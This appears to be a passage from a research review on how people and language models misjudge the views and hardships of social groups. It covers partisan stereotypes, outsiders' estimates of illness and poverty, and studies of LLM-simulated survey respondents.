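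Participants knew which side cared more about each of the five foundations. But they put the average difference between a typical liberal and a typical conservative at 1.41 points on a six-point scale, when the real difference was 0.57. Their estimate was also larger than the 0.98-point difference between people who had placed themselves at the extreme ends of the political scale. The researchers made this second comparison to check whether participants had exaggerated because they took "typical" to mean a model party loyalist.

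The biggest error was underestimating how much conservatives care about harm. When people guessed how relevant suffering was to a conservative's moral decisions, their ratings averaged 2.46, while conservatives' own answers averaged 3.43, a difference of 1.24 standard deviations (Cohen's *d* = 1.24). Conservatives also underestimated how much their own side cares about harm, but by less.

Liberals exaggerated more than conservatives or moderates overall, but the pattern varied by question. For the relevance of harm, the real gap between liberals and conservatives was 0.57. Liberals guessed 1.78, moderates 0.97 and conservatives 0.58. For the relevance of purity, the real gap was 0.69, and conservatives exaggerated it slightly more than liberals did, guessing 1.53 against 1.39. The study therefore does not show that conservatives are better judges of people in general. The sample was also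 not representative of the country, and conservatives who visit a university research website may know more liberals than most conservatives do.

Liberals also overstated how liberal other liberals' morals were, and conservatives overstated how conservative other conservatives' morals were. Outgroup homogeneity and prejudice against the other side can't easily explain this, or why moderates shared both stereotypes. Representativeness can explain both, because the same traits distinguish liberals from conservatives whoever is judging. However, an earlier study of Democrats and Republicans by Charles Judd and Bernadette Park (1993) found more exaggeration about the outgroup than the ingroup, especially among people who identified strongly with their own party. More recently, *Partisans Overestimate Their Side's Intolerance*, which reports four studies with 7,082 participants, found that both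 Democrats and Republicans thought their own side was more extreme than it was. The errors were largest for intolerance, such as opposition to friendships with people from the other party.

### Too little variety within each party

In *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes*, Dias, Lelkes and Pearl measured how varied people think each party's opinions are. Asking about a typical liberal can't measure this because it produces only one number. Participants instead placed tokens on an 11-point scale to show where 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans would stand on abortion access, border control or gun control. The researchers calculated the average and standard deviation of each person's tokens. The five studies had 9,405 participants in total, including one sample of 2,069 that matched American adults on age, gender, education, region and race.

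People saw less than half the variety that really existed in each party. The errors in the standard deviation, in scale points, were nearly as large for people's own party as for the other one:

| Who judged | Variety missed among Democrats | Variety missed among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.37 | 1.46 |
| Republicans | 1.59 | 1.55 |

Outsiders saw 0.22 points less variety than insiders among Democrats, but 0.09 points more among Republicans. Averaging the two gives an outgroup homogeneity effect of 0.07 points, while insiders and outsiders alike underestimated variety by about 1.5 points. A study that only compared how people saw the two parties would have found almost nothing and missed the much larger error that both parties share.

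Participants spread their tokens widely when asked about Americans' and Canadians' preferences for blue or pink, but placed die-hard baseball fans in a narrow cluster, which suggests that they weren't simply piling tokens together because it was easier. People who were better with numbers did no better at judging the spread. Paying participants for accuracy did not change the spread either, although it made some of the averages less extreme.

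Dias and colleagues found that participants placed the average Democrat or Republican too far toward the extreme about as often as too close to the middle. This conflicts with most research on the subject, and the team suggests that earlier findings may partly be an artefact of asking for a single number. That can't be the whole explanation, because in one of their own studies people's single-number answers correlated strongly with the averages of their tokens (*r* = 0.84). The questions also differed between studies. Abortion and gun control are constantly in the news, so people may know better where each party stands on them than how much a conservative cares about harm.

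The individual errors also largely disappeared when the team pooled everybody's tokens. Suppose half the participants put all 20 Republicans at point 7 and the other half put them all at point 10. Each participant imagines a uniform party, but the pooled tokens show a divided one. Similarly, a researcher who combines the guesses of many respondents simulated by a language model might get a realistic spread of opinion even if each respondent describes a party in which everybody agrees.

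### Republicans and green products

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans about environmentally friendly shopping. The participants rated six statements from 1 to 5 for themselves, and then guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Republicans averaged 3.73, which indicates support for green products, but Democrats guessed 2.16, which would indicate opposition. This error was very large (*d* = 1.49). Republicans guessed 3.96 for Democrats, who averaged 4.15 (*d* = 0.24).

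Only the Democrats exaggerated the difference. The two parties' own answers were 0.42 points apart, but Democrats placed Republicans 1.99 points from the Democrats' actual average, nearly five times the real gap. Republicans placed Democrats only 0.23 points from the Republicans' actual average, so they underestimated the difference. The Republicans came from an online research panel and may be greener than most Republicans, or may have overstated how green they are. But the true Republican average would have to be more than a point and a half lower for the Democrats' guess to be correct.

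The team then let the participants talk to a chatbot, GPT-4o, instructed to answer as a typical member of the other party. To find out how accurate these bots were, the researchers gave them the same six statements and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model assigned to each. This allows a direct comparison with people:

| Source | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
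|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own answers | 4.15 | 3.73 | 0.42 |
| Guesses by members of the other party | 3.96 | 2.16 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4o speaking as a party member | 4.58 | 3.08 | 1.49 |

The gap between GPT-4o's Democrat and Republican bots was three and a half times the real one, slightly less than the gap between the two parties' guesses. The model described Republicans more accurately than Democrats did, but described Democrats less accurately than Republicans did. Both bots were about 0.6 standard deviations more extreme than the people they represented, whereas nearly all of the human error came from Democrats' beliefs about Republicans. GPT-4o would therefore have looked clearly better than human judgement if the study had asked only Democrats for guesses, but like a source of exaggeration if it had asked only Republicans.

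A bot that exaggerates a group's views can still inform people whose own picture of that group is more exaggerated. After ten minutes with the Republican bot, Democrats' average error fell from 1.68 points to about 1.05. Republicans improved less because they had little error to correct. The study had no control group that skipped the conversation, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from talking to the bot and how much from answering the same questions twice.

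### Models that place the parties on issues

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that models exaggerate more than people do. The researchers used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. One asks about health insurance on a scale from 1 (a government plan) to 7 (private plans). Respondents place themselves on this scale, and then place the Democratic Party and the Republican Party. The researchers asked six models, all now old and including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, to place the parties too, so that they could compare the models' guesses with people's guesses and with what party supporters said about themselves.

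They adapted a measure from Bordalo and colleagues, which for Republicans amounts to

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{guess for Republicans} - \text{Republicans' own average}}{\text{Republicans' own average} - \text{Democrats' own average}}$$

A correct guess scores 0. If Democrats average 3 and Republicans average 5, guessing that Republicans average 6 scores 0.5, because it overshoots by half of the real gap. The simple multiplication rule used for red hair would score 1 if applied to two bell curves.

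People scored 0.44 on average. Every model scored higher, ranging from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, with GPT-4 at 0.89. The models placed Republicans too high on the scale and Democrats too low, and both errors were generally larger than people's.

The exact figures deserve some caution. With party averages of 3 and 5, a score of 1.66 would mean a guess of 8.3 on a scale that ends at 7. Averages that high must come partly from issues on which the parties' supporters are closer together, where even a modest error is large compared with the real gap. The scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.16 around the human average of 0.44, and one of 2.19 for Llama 3 8B. With only ten questions, the difference between Llama 3 8B and people could easily be chance, but GPT-3.5 and Gemini differ from people by much more.

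A second problem affects both the human and the model guesses. People and models were asked to place the party, but their answers were compared with the positions of its supporters. A party's politicians and platform may be more extreme than its voters, so someone who places the Republican Party at 6 when its supporters average 5 may not be wrong. It is therefore unclear how much either people or models exaggerated. The problem affects the comparison between them less, since both answered the same question.

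Jeoung and colleagues also tested the models on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, using the answers of 919 people as the benchmark. Five of the six models exaggerated, with scores between 0.02 and 0.90. Llama 3 8B scored –0.33, which means that on average it placed Republicans too close to Democrats. The study didn't collect human guesses for these questions, but Graham and colleagues had done so some years earlier. On the same measure, their published averages give a score of about 1.1 for people's guesses about conservatives, or 0.9 without a loyalty score on which the two sides hardly differed. At most one of the models reached that level. The comparison is rough, because the samples differ and "conservative" does not mean quite the same as "Republican". Still, it suggests that these models exaggerated more than people on policy issues, but as much as people or less on moral values.

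For *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Aliah Zewail and colleagues asked several versions of GPT about the morals of the average person in 48 countries and compared the results with a survey of 93,198 people. The models overestimated some values, especially care, and underestimated others, especially purity. UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* quotes the team's conclusion that models "stereotype the moral values of non-Western populations in predictable ways", which implies that the errors depend on the country. If the errors were the same everywhere, they would leave the differences between countries intact.

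The researchers had suspected this, according to PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, because much of the training text is Western. People tend to credit groups like their own with more good qualities than other groups, and a model trained mostly on Western writing might favor the West in the same way. The study compared the models' answers with each country's own answers, not with what foreigners believe about that country. An American asked about the morals of the average Egyptian might do better or worse than GPT, so the study doesn't show whether the models exaggerate more or less than people do.

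### Personas with a life story

The models in these studies had to describe a group correctly, whereas a simulated Democrat has to repeat the mistakes that real Democrats make about Republicans. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could do this. They worried that a model told to be a Democrat would answer the way outsiders imagine Democrats do, which is close to what Wang and colleagues call misportrayal.

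Kang and colleagues replaced the usual short identity prompts with long invented life stories. They used base models, which haven't had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, because that training tends to make answers more alike. The base model played an interviewee and answered open-ended questions from an oral history project one at a time, with all its earlier answers in its context. A second model rejected any answer that contradicted the story so far or contained computer code or other stray text. The team collected around 41,000 stories, each built from ten questions and averaging about 2,100 words. They then picked stories whose narrators matched the people in a real survey and had the model answer the survey as each narrator.

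One of the surveys measured how much partisans expect each party to undermine democracy for its own benefit. People expect this of their opponents much more than the opponents expect it of themselves. The gap for Democrats is the difference between their view of Republicans and Republicans' view of their own party, and the gap for Republicans is the same measure with the parties swapped. The table gives these gaps for real partisans, for the backstory models that matched them best and worst overall, and for a rival method in which GPT-4o reasons about a persona using notes from simulated experts.

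| Who answered | Gap for Democrats | Gap for Republicans | *d* for Democrats | *d* for Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real partisans | 0.445 | 0.398 | 1.89 | 1.95 |
| Qwen2-72B with backstories | 0.381 | 0.374 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with backstories | 0.193 | 0.158 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o with expert notes | 0.460 | 0.499 | 3.60 | 4.56 |

All five models with backstories produced a smaller gap than people did, some only slightly smaller and others less than half as large. The same models also fell short with shorter prompts. Measured by *d*, the partisan misperception was about twice as strong in GPT-4o as in people, mostly because GPT-4o's simulated partisans agreed with one another too much. *d* is the gap divided by the standard deviation, and the standard deviation works out to about 0.24 among real respondents but only 0.13 among GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's gap itself was almost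 exactly right for Democrats and a quarter too large for Republicans.

Another survey asked partisans to rate both parties on qualities such as morality and intelligence. Real members of a party rated it about 1.6 points higher than their opponents did. Models given backstories produced gaps of 0.7 to 1.3, so the simulated partisans were less hostile than real ones. GPT-4o came closer, with gaps of 1.3 for Democrats and 1.5 for Republicans, but its answers again varied much too little, and its simulated partisans rarely called the other side "a lot more immoral".

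The results were most erratic for partisans' beliefs about what the other side thinks. Real partisans tend to overestimate how extreme their opponents' ratings are, and Republicans did so by 1.18 points. Given only a list of questions and answers about the persona's age, party and so on, Qwen2.5-72B produced an overestimate of 4.50 points, nearly four times the human figure. With backstories, it produced 1.06. Llama 3.1 70B's simulated Republicans underestimated the extremity of these ratings by 0.77 points with the short list, but overestimated it by 1.01 with backstories. Even with backstories, Qwen2-72B produced an overestimate of 2.72 points, more than twice the human figure.

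Longer stories and consistent ones both helped. In a test of one model, Mistral-Small, on this last survey, the check for contradictions reduced the distance between the simulated answers and the real distribution by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

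## How outsiders judge the hardship of a group's life

Healthy people usually expect life with a serious illness or disability to be worse than people who have one say it is. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger named this the disability paradox in 1999, after interviewing 153 disabled people, more than half of whom described their quality of life as good or excellent. For other hardships, such as poverty and racial inequality, there is good evidence that outsiders underestimate the difficulty.

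### The disability paradox

In 1978 David Sackett and George Torrance asked dialysis patients to rate their quality of life from 0 to 1. The patients averaged 0.56, while healthy people guessed 0.39. This gap does not show who was wrong, because patients may exaggerate how well they are doing, either to avoid seeming like complainers or because they remember the good moments best.

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, recorded people's moods as they happened to avoid relying on memory. They gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, education, race and sex. For a week, the devices beeped at random times, about every 90 minutes, and participants rated their mood at that moment from –2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Participants also estimated how much time they spent in each mood in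 a typical week. Afterwards, the researchers described a dialysis patient's life to the healthy participants and asked them to estimate their own moods if they lived that way. They told most of them to imagine having lived that way for at least a year.

| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimated for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
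| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | –0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | |

The patients' moods were only 0.13 points lower than the healthy people's, a difference small enough to be chance. But the healthy people predicted that their average mood on dialysis would be negative, when the patients' average was positive. The patients showed little sign of exaggerating. Their memory of the week matched their recorded moods almost exactly, whereas healthy people remembered their week as worse than it had been.

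The patients were accurate about their own lives but exaggerated the difference between sick and healthy people, though less than outsiders did. They thought they would be 0.55 points happier if they had never been ill, about four times the measured difference between the groups. The healthy people's estimates imply a difference of 1.05 points.

The study was too small to rule out a real difference in mood of up to about 0.2 points. Only 35% of eligible patients took part, but most of those who declined filled in a short questionnaire, and their average mood was much the same (0.74). A long illness may also change what people mean by "very pleasant". Riis and colleagues doubt this, because they had found in other research that the gap between patients and outsiders persists on scales with more precisely defined points. However, the review *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, by Peter Ubel and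 colleagues (2005), concludes both that patients misreport their well-being and that healthy people mispredict how illness would make them feel.

### The focusing illusion

Healthy people may make this error because they think about the illness much more than patients do. A man who has been paralysed for ten years spends most of his day thinking about other things, such as lunch or gossip, but someone imagining his life thinks mainly about the paralysis. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, call this the focusing illusion, in which people who judge a whole life while attending to one part of it give that part too much weight.

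They tested the idea on 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in California. Each student rated satisfaction with life from –5 to 5, either for themselves or for a student with similar values and interests at one of the other universities. Californians were 2.35 points more satisfied with their climate, but the two regions differed by only 0.01 points in satisfaction with life overall. Students who rated someone else expected Californians to be about 0.6 points more satisfied overall, whichever region they lived in. They correctly expected Californians to like their weather more, but wrongly assumed that this made Californians more satisfied with their lives.

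Students in the same study also made a larger error, unrelated to California. They rated their own lives 2.79 on average but rated the lives of similar students elsewhere only 1.99. Schkade and Kahneman suggest that people expect their own lives to go better than other people's. An outsider may therefore overstate the hardship of a group's life without holding any stereotype about that group. Researchers can tell the two errors apart only by asking outsiders about an advantaged group as well as a disadvantaged one.

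Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006), in *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?*, asked working women in Texas what percentage of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood, and what percentage of a day people in various situations typically spend that way.

| Group | Actual time in a bad mood | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Household income below $20,000 | 32.0% | 57.7% |
| Household income above $100,000 | 19.8% | 25.7% |
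| No health insurance | 26.6% | 49.7% |
| Excellent benefits at work | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| Closely supervised at work | 36.5% | 64.3% |
| Not closely supervised | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| Women over 40 living alone | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Married women over 40 | 23.1% | 27.9% |

The predictions were within six points of the truth for all four better-off groups, but between 20 and 28 points too high for the worse-off groups. The women therefore exaggerated the differences by overestimating how unhappy the worse-off groups were, rather than how happy the better-off groups were. Some of the women belonged to the groups they were judging, so these figures probably understate the error of true outsiders.

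Aknin, Norton and Dunn (2009), in *From wealth to well-being?*, found the same pattern in a broader sample. They asked 429 Americans to rate their own lives from 0 to 10 and to predict how people at ten levels of household income would rate theirs. The predictions were fairly accurate for incomes of $90,000 and above but much too low for $55,000 and below. In a second study, 315 people made nearly the same predictions about how happy they themselves would be at each income, so a stereotype about poor people can't be the whole explanation.

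Members of a group are also subject to the focusing illusion. In an experiment by Fritz Strack and colleagues, students said how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the last month. Their answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but strongly correlated (*r* = 0.66) when the dating question came first. Asking people about their disability before asking about their life might shift their answers in the same way, which would make insiders' answers more like outsiders'.

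Knowing someone in a group seems to make outsiders less likely to exaggerate its hardship. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often people with paraplegia were in good and bad moods. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia guessed that such people were in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20% for bad moods and 53% for good ones. Students were not randomly assigned to know someone with paraplegia, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap.

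### Pretending to be disabled

Schools and workplaces sometimes have people wear a blindfold or use a wheelchair for a few minutes to understand disability better. Arielle Silverman, Jason Gwinn and Leaf Van Boven (2015) found that this can backfire. After simulating blindness, participants judged blind people less capable of working and living independently than other participants did. They also expected to adapt more slowly if they went blind themselves.

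Wearing a blindfold for a few minutes shows someone what it is like to lose their sight suddenly, with no training and no cane, but very little about the life of a person who has had years to learn how to get around. Imagining blindness has the same problem. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), drawing on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, explains that people judging a blind person's happiness ask themselves how it would feel to *become* blind. They also imagine it happening to themselves, and so ignore how the other person may differ from them.

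Silverman and colleagues measured beliefs about blind people's abilities, not their happiness, and someone could think that blind people are dependent on others but content. Still, an outsider who underestimates what blind people can do will probably also overestimate how often blindness frustrates them. An outsider imitating a blind person has to do the same sort of imagining, so the imitation may contain the same mistake.

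### Underestimated inequality

Americans tend to underestimate Black Americans' economic disadvantage. Michael Kraus, Julian Rucker and Jennifer Richeson (2017) asked Black and White Americans about several measures of economic well-being and compared the answers with federal statistics. On average, participants overestimated how equal the two groups were by about 25%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Misperceptions about racial wealth gap examined in new report*. For every $100 that White households had, Black households actually had about $57 in income and $5 in wealth, Rankin (2017) reports in *Study Finds White People Wildly Overestimate Racial Economic Equality*. Wealthy White people made the largest errors, but Black participants also overestimated equality.

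The error is largest for wealth. *The misperception of racial economic equality* (Onyeador, Kraus and colleagues) reports that a nationally representative sample of 1,008 adults underestimated the wealth gap by around 40 percentage points for 1963 and 80 points for 2016. An error of 80 points is close to the largest possible, since a person who believed the groups were equally wealthy would be wrong by about 95 points on Rankin's figures. Respondents also thought the gap had closed much more since 1963 than it had.

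People know more about income than about wealth. In three online studies with almost 700 American adults, participants estimated typical Black and Hispanic household incomes fairly accurately (Martin and Nezlek, 2014, *The White Ceiling Heuristic and the Underestimation of Asian-American Income*). This may be because wages are easier to observe than savings, debts and inheritances. Participants in the first two studies greatly overestimated how many Americans live in poverty, so people do not consistently underestimate economic hardship.

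Participants also estimated Asian Americans' income as slightly lower than White Americans', although it had been higher for about three decades. In the third study, this error was larger among people who believed more strongly that White Americans are privileged. Martin and Nezlek think people assume, as a rule of thumb, that no minority earns more than the majority. This gives them roughly the right answer for Black and Hispanic Americans, but leads them to underestimate the income of a minority that does earn more.

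None of these researchers asked how hard life is. An outsider who underestimates a gap in wealth might still overestimate the resulting gap in happiness. In the Texas study, women predicted a difference in mood between low and high incomes that was 2.6 times the real one. Suppose an outsider believes an income gap is half its true size but exaggerates its effect on mood by the same factor of 2.6. The errors partly cancel, so the outsider overstates the difference in mood by about 30%.

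### The thick-skin bias

People also think that bad experiences do less harm to the poor. Cheek and Shafir (2020), in *The thick skin bias in judgments about people in poverty*, found this in 18 studies, for major and minor events and among both professionals and laypeople. In one study, a nationally representative sample of 771 Americans read about someone described as "financially stable" or "financially unstable". The events included being kept awake by noise, almost being hit by a speeding car and being ignored at a city council meeting. Respondents expected these events to distress the poorer person less, by between 0.39 and 0.49 standard deviations, according to slides of a talk by Shafir (Institute for Fiscal Studies, 2020).

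The effect also appeared for events that respondents considered equally likely for rich and poor, so it does not depend on thinking that the poor are used to such events because they happen to them more often. People seem to believe that poverty toughens a person in general. Cheek and Shafir distinguish this bias from dehumanising the poor, so someone may have it without thinking of poor people as less than fully human.

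The bias extends to serious harm. In *People believe sexual harassment and domestic violence are less harmful for women in poverty*, Cheek, Bandt-Law and Sinclair (2023) found across four studies with 3,052 participants that people wrongly thought harassment and abuse hurt poor women less than affluent women. This belief made participants more likely to neglect poorer victims.

These results and those of Kahneman and colleagues, whose participants thought people on low incomes were miserable, can both be true, because how bad a life is overall is different from how much worse one more event makes it. Suppose a judge believes that a poor woman spends 58% of her time in a bad mood and a rich woman 26%, and expects a week of noisy nights to raise these figures to 61% and 40%. If the poor woman's true figure is below 58% and the noise would add ten points for each woman, the judge overestimates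 the poor woman's misery but underestimates the effect of the noise on her.

Believing that a group's members have hard lives may cause people to underestimate those members' pain. Sophie Trawalter, Kelly Hoffman and Adam Waytz (2012) found that Americans expected Black people to feel less pain than White people from the same injury. The researchers traced this mainly to beliefs about status and hardship rather than to race itself. Someone who rates a group's life as very hard is therefore not necessarily more sympathetic to its members.

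### Weaker emotions in other groups

Kommattam and colleagues (2019), among others, found that people perceive less intense emotions in members of other ethnic groups than in members of their own. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) tested whether language models do the same. It assigned identities to four models and had them judge the feelings of someone from the same group or a different one. A model might be told "You are a white person", read that a Black person felt sad after dozens of job rejections, and then rate the strength of that sadness from 0 to 100.

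The stories came from 6,050 real accounts of emotional events. The researchers used each story with many combinations of identities, so differences between the stories could not affect the comparison. The identities covered four racial or ethnic groups, 21 nationalities and five religions, and the researchers tried seven versions of the prompt.

The models usually predicted stronger emotions when the two identities matched. The gap was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. For race and ethnicity, it was about 27 points on the 100-point scale, or 1.73 standard deviations of the average ratings across identity pairs. With the stories rewritten in the third person, the gap fell to about 13 points, so wording accounted for much of it.

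The pattern was much weaker in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. Its average gap was 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 2.11 for the smaller Llama. For religion, the 70B model predicted slightly stronger emotions for outsiders than for insiders in five of the seven versions. All four models are now old, and three of them are small, so the study is weak evidence of whether current models do the same.

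The models rated joy, pride and relief as well as sadness and fear. A model that predicts weaker emotions of every kind for an outgroup understates its members' pleasures along with their suffering, and may still get the balance between them right. Hou and colleagues did not compare the ratings with how strongly the writers had felt, so the models given an outsider's identity may have predicted too little emotion, or those given an insider's identity too much.

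This setup also differs from how researchers usually use simulated respondents. When a researcher instructs a model to describe its life as a Black woman, the simulated woman is judging her own experience. The gap that Hou and colleagues measured would therefore not arise, but the model could still exaggerate how hard her life is.

### Well-being and unfair treatment

Outsiders overstate hardship most clearly when they judge the everyday mood of people with a lasting, conspicuous disadvantage, such as an illness or a low income. The disadvantage is all outsiders know about these people, so they think about little else. They are more likely to understate hardship when they judge how unequal two groups are or how much a particular event hurts.

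Unfair treatment may be especially hard for a majority to imagine. In *If I were you*, Milshtein, Serhan and Shamay-Tsoory (2025) asked Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel to imagine themselves in short scenes that depended on belonging to one group. In one scene, an Israeli soldier at a checkpoint shouts and points a rifle at an Arab woman. In another, an Arab man with a knife runs toward a Jewish woman. Members of the Jewish majority found scenes about the other group harder to imagine, less plausible and less relevant to themselves than members of the Arab minority did. The first of the two experiments had only 58 participants, and the researchers measured how easily people could imagine the scenes, not how much hardship they thought the other group faced. Still, people who can hardly imagine being stopped at a checkpoint may overlook it when they estimate how hard life is for those who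 are often stopped.

A question such as "How hard is it to be a member of this group?" mixes all of these things. One person may think of money, another of insults in the street, and a third of how cheerful group members seem. An outsider could underestimate how often discrimination happens and how much each incident hurts, but still overrate the hardship of the group's life because discrimination is all that comes to mind.

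The studies also use different benchmarks. Riis and colleagues compared outsiders' predictions with patients' moods, while Kraus and colleagues used government statistics. The choice of benchmark affects whether a judgement counts as exaggerated. The dialysis patients were almost as happy as the healthy participants, but rated their own health 3.8 on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), compared with 2.2 for the healthy group. An outsider who said they have a hard life would be exaggerating if this meant that they feel unhappy, but not if it meant that they are in poor health.

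### Whether insiders' reports are the right standard

Adaptation makes it unclear how much weight insiders' reports of happiness should get. The economist Amartya Sen argued that happiness is a poor measure of welfare because people who live with lasting deprivation may learn to want less and to enjoy what little they have. If so, insiders may rate their hardship as low because they have come to expect less. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to applying this argument to disability. She argues that dismissing disabled people's contentment as adaptation already assumes that disability is bad for them.

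The dialysis study supports each side in part. The patients reported their good moods many times a day as they felt them, so the moods were not an illusion. But people care about more than mood, and Riis and colleagues acknowledge that an illness may also affect a person's achievements, identity or sense of meaning. A health service that relied on outsiders' estimates might spend too much on conditions that cause less unhappiness than expected, while one that relied on mood alone might see little value in paying to cure kidney failure.

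Insiders' reports of discrimination also depend on whether they are describing themselves or their group. Donald Taylor and colleagues (1990) found that Haitian and South Asian immigrant women in Montreal reported more discrimination against their group than against themselves. Faye Crosby had earlier found something similar among working women in a Boston suburb. They earned less than men in comparable jobs and knew that employers discriminated against women, but did not feel they had been treated unfairly themselves.

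If the women in such a study are typical of their group and use the scale in the same way for both questions, the two averages should be equal. When they aren't, the women must be underestimating the discrimination they face themselves, overestimating what others face, or both. People can underreport the discrimination they face even if they all reason sensibly. Suppose employers hire 30% of White applicants and 20% of equally qualified Black applicants. Out of 100 Black applicants, 80 are rejected, but 70 would have been rejected even at the White hiring rate. Each of the 80 can reasonably conclude that race probably wasn't the reason. If they all say so, the survey records no discrimination, even though ten of them would otherwise have been hired.

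Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2019), in *Overconfidence and Prejudice*, give a theoretical reason why insiders might instead overestimate discrimination. They imagine someone who is certain that he is more capable than he really is. His results in life are worse than he thinks he deserves, so he looks for an explanation and concludes that people discriminate against his group. For a person who belongs to a single group, their general result reduces to

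$$\text{overestimate of discrimination} = (\tilde{a} - a)\,\frac{v_\eta}{v_\eta + v_q}$$

Here *a* is the person's true ability, *ã* is what he believes it to be, *v*<sub>q</sub> is the variance in his own results due to chance, and *v*<sub>η</sub> is the variance of the error in the direct evidence he sees about discrimination. If he overrates himself by 2 points and the two variances are equal, he overestimates discrimination by 1 point. If *v*<sub>η</sub> is only a quarter of *v*<sub>q</sub>, he overestimates it by 0.4 points.

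If the theory is right, outsiders who report less discrimination than insiders do may be closer to the truth. But Heidhues and colleagues assume that discrimination affects every member of a group equally, so an overconfident person should think he suffers from it as much as anyone else in the group. The women in Montreal and Boston instead reported less discrimination against themselves than against their group. Overconfidence may still raise insiders' estimates, but it can't explain this difference.

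The wording of a question can decide whether outsiders seem to overstate or understate a group's hardship. Suppose members of a group rate the difficulty of their own lives at 2.6 out of 5 on average, and that of a typical member's life at 3.6. Outsiders who estimate 3.1 overstate the difficulty by half a point compared with the first rating, but understate it by half a point compared with the second. This problem affects the difficulty ratings for racial groups that researchers have collected from people and models.

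## What it is like to be a member: people and models answer for 16 groups

The ratings come from the study in which insiders, outsiders and language models all wrote about what it is like to be a member of a group in American society. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models cannot replace human participants*, describe it in detail, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2025. The team chose 16 identities on five axes, with two political topics for each axis:

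| Axis | Identities | Political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Black, White, Asian | Healthcare, criminal justice |
| Gender | Woman, man, non-binary person | Immigration, gun regulation |
| Race and gender | Black woman, Black man, White woman, White man | Healthcare, gun regulation |
| Age | Baby Boomer (59–77), Millennial (27–42), Generation Z (18–26) | Immigration, criminal justice |
| Disability | ADD or ADHD, impaired vision, no disability | Immigration, climate change |

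The team recruited 3,200 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, with 100 insiders and 100 outsiders for each of the 16 identities. Insiders wrote about their own lives, and outsiders wrote as if they had the identity.

The four models date from 2023. Llama 2 Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored are small models that anyone can download, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are larger models from OpenAI. Wizard Vicuna's developer had removed moralising answers from its training data, which let the team check whether errors also appeared in a model without the usual safety training. Each model wrote 100 short paragraphs per identity for each question. When a model refused to speak as a member of the group, which happened less than 5% of the time, the team asked again.

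For each axis, the team chose two political topics from a list of seven, picking those on which that axis's groups differed most in a large 2022 survey. The groups will therefore look further apart here than on a typical political question. Participants on the race axis also explained whether they found three messages toxic, and those on the gender axis rewrote three complaints in a positive way.

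### How challenging life seems

After writing, participants rated from 1 to 5 how hard their own paragraph made life in American society seem. For race, and for race combined with gender, outsiders tended to give higher ratings than insiders. The models' paragraphs scored higher still. GPT-4 exaggerated the difficulty more for White men and White women than for Black men and Black women.

Wang and colleagues report this pattern in the supplement, under a chart of the average ratings, and not as one of their main findings. They describe it only for the two axes that involve race. This is a little surprising, because the evidence that outsiders overstate hardship is otherwise strongest for illness and disability.

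The focusing illusion could explain part of the human error. A White participant who writes as a Black man will probably think mainly about racism. It is less clear what hardship a Black participant would focus on when writing as a White man. A simpler explanation is that people expect others' lives to go worse than their own, as Schkade and Kahneman's students did. That would raise outsiders' ratings for every group.

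GPT-4's larger error for White people matters to anyone who wants to study inequality with simulated respondents. The gap in difficulty that a model reports between Black and White people is

$$\text{model's gap} = \text{insiders' gap} + (\text{error for Black people} - \text{error for White people})$$

Hullman and colleagues warn that a simulation can be right on average and still distort a comparison if its errors depend on the trait being compared, as GPT-4's do here. If Black insiders rate life as harder than White insiders do, GPT-4 makes the racial gap look smaller than it is, while making life look too hard for everyone.

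The scale's upper limit may contribute to this, because a model has less room to overstate difficulty for a group whose members already give high ratings. A model that described every life as very hard would err most on the groups with the lowest ratings.

The averages are also imprecise. With 100 people in each set and a standard deviation of about one point, two averages must differ by roughly 0.28 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The direction of the pattern is therefore more reliable than its exact size for any one identity.

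### People rated themselves, and GPT-3.5 rated the models

The comparison between insiders and outsiders is reasonably fair, since both rated their own paragraphs. But GPT-3.5 rated everything the models wrote, after reading three examples that the researchers had written and scored 1, 3 and 5. The example scored 1 calls life in America "pretty easy" and mentions privilege, while the one scored 5 mentions daily obstacles and "systemic pressures".

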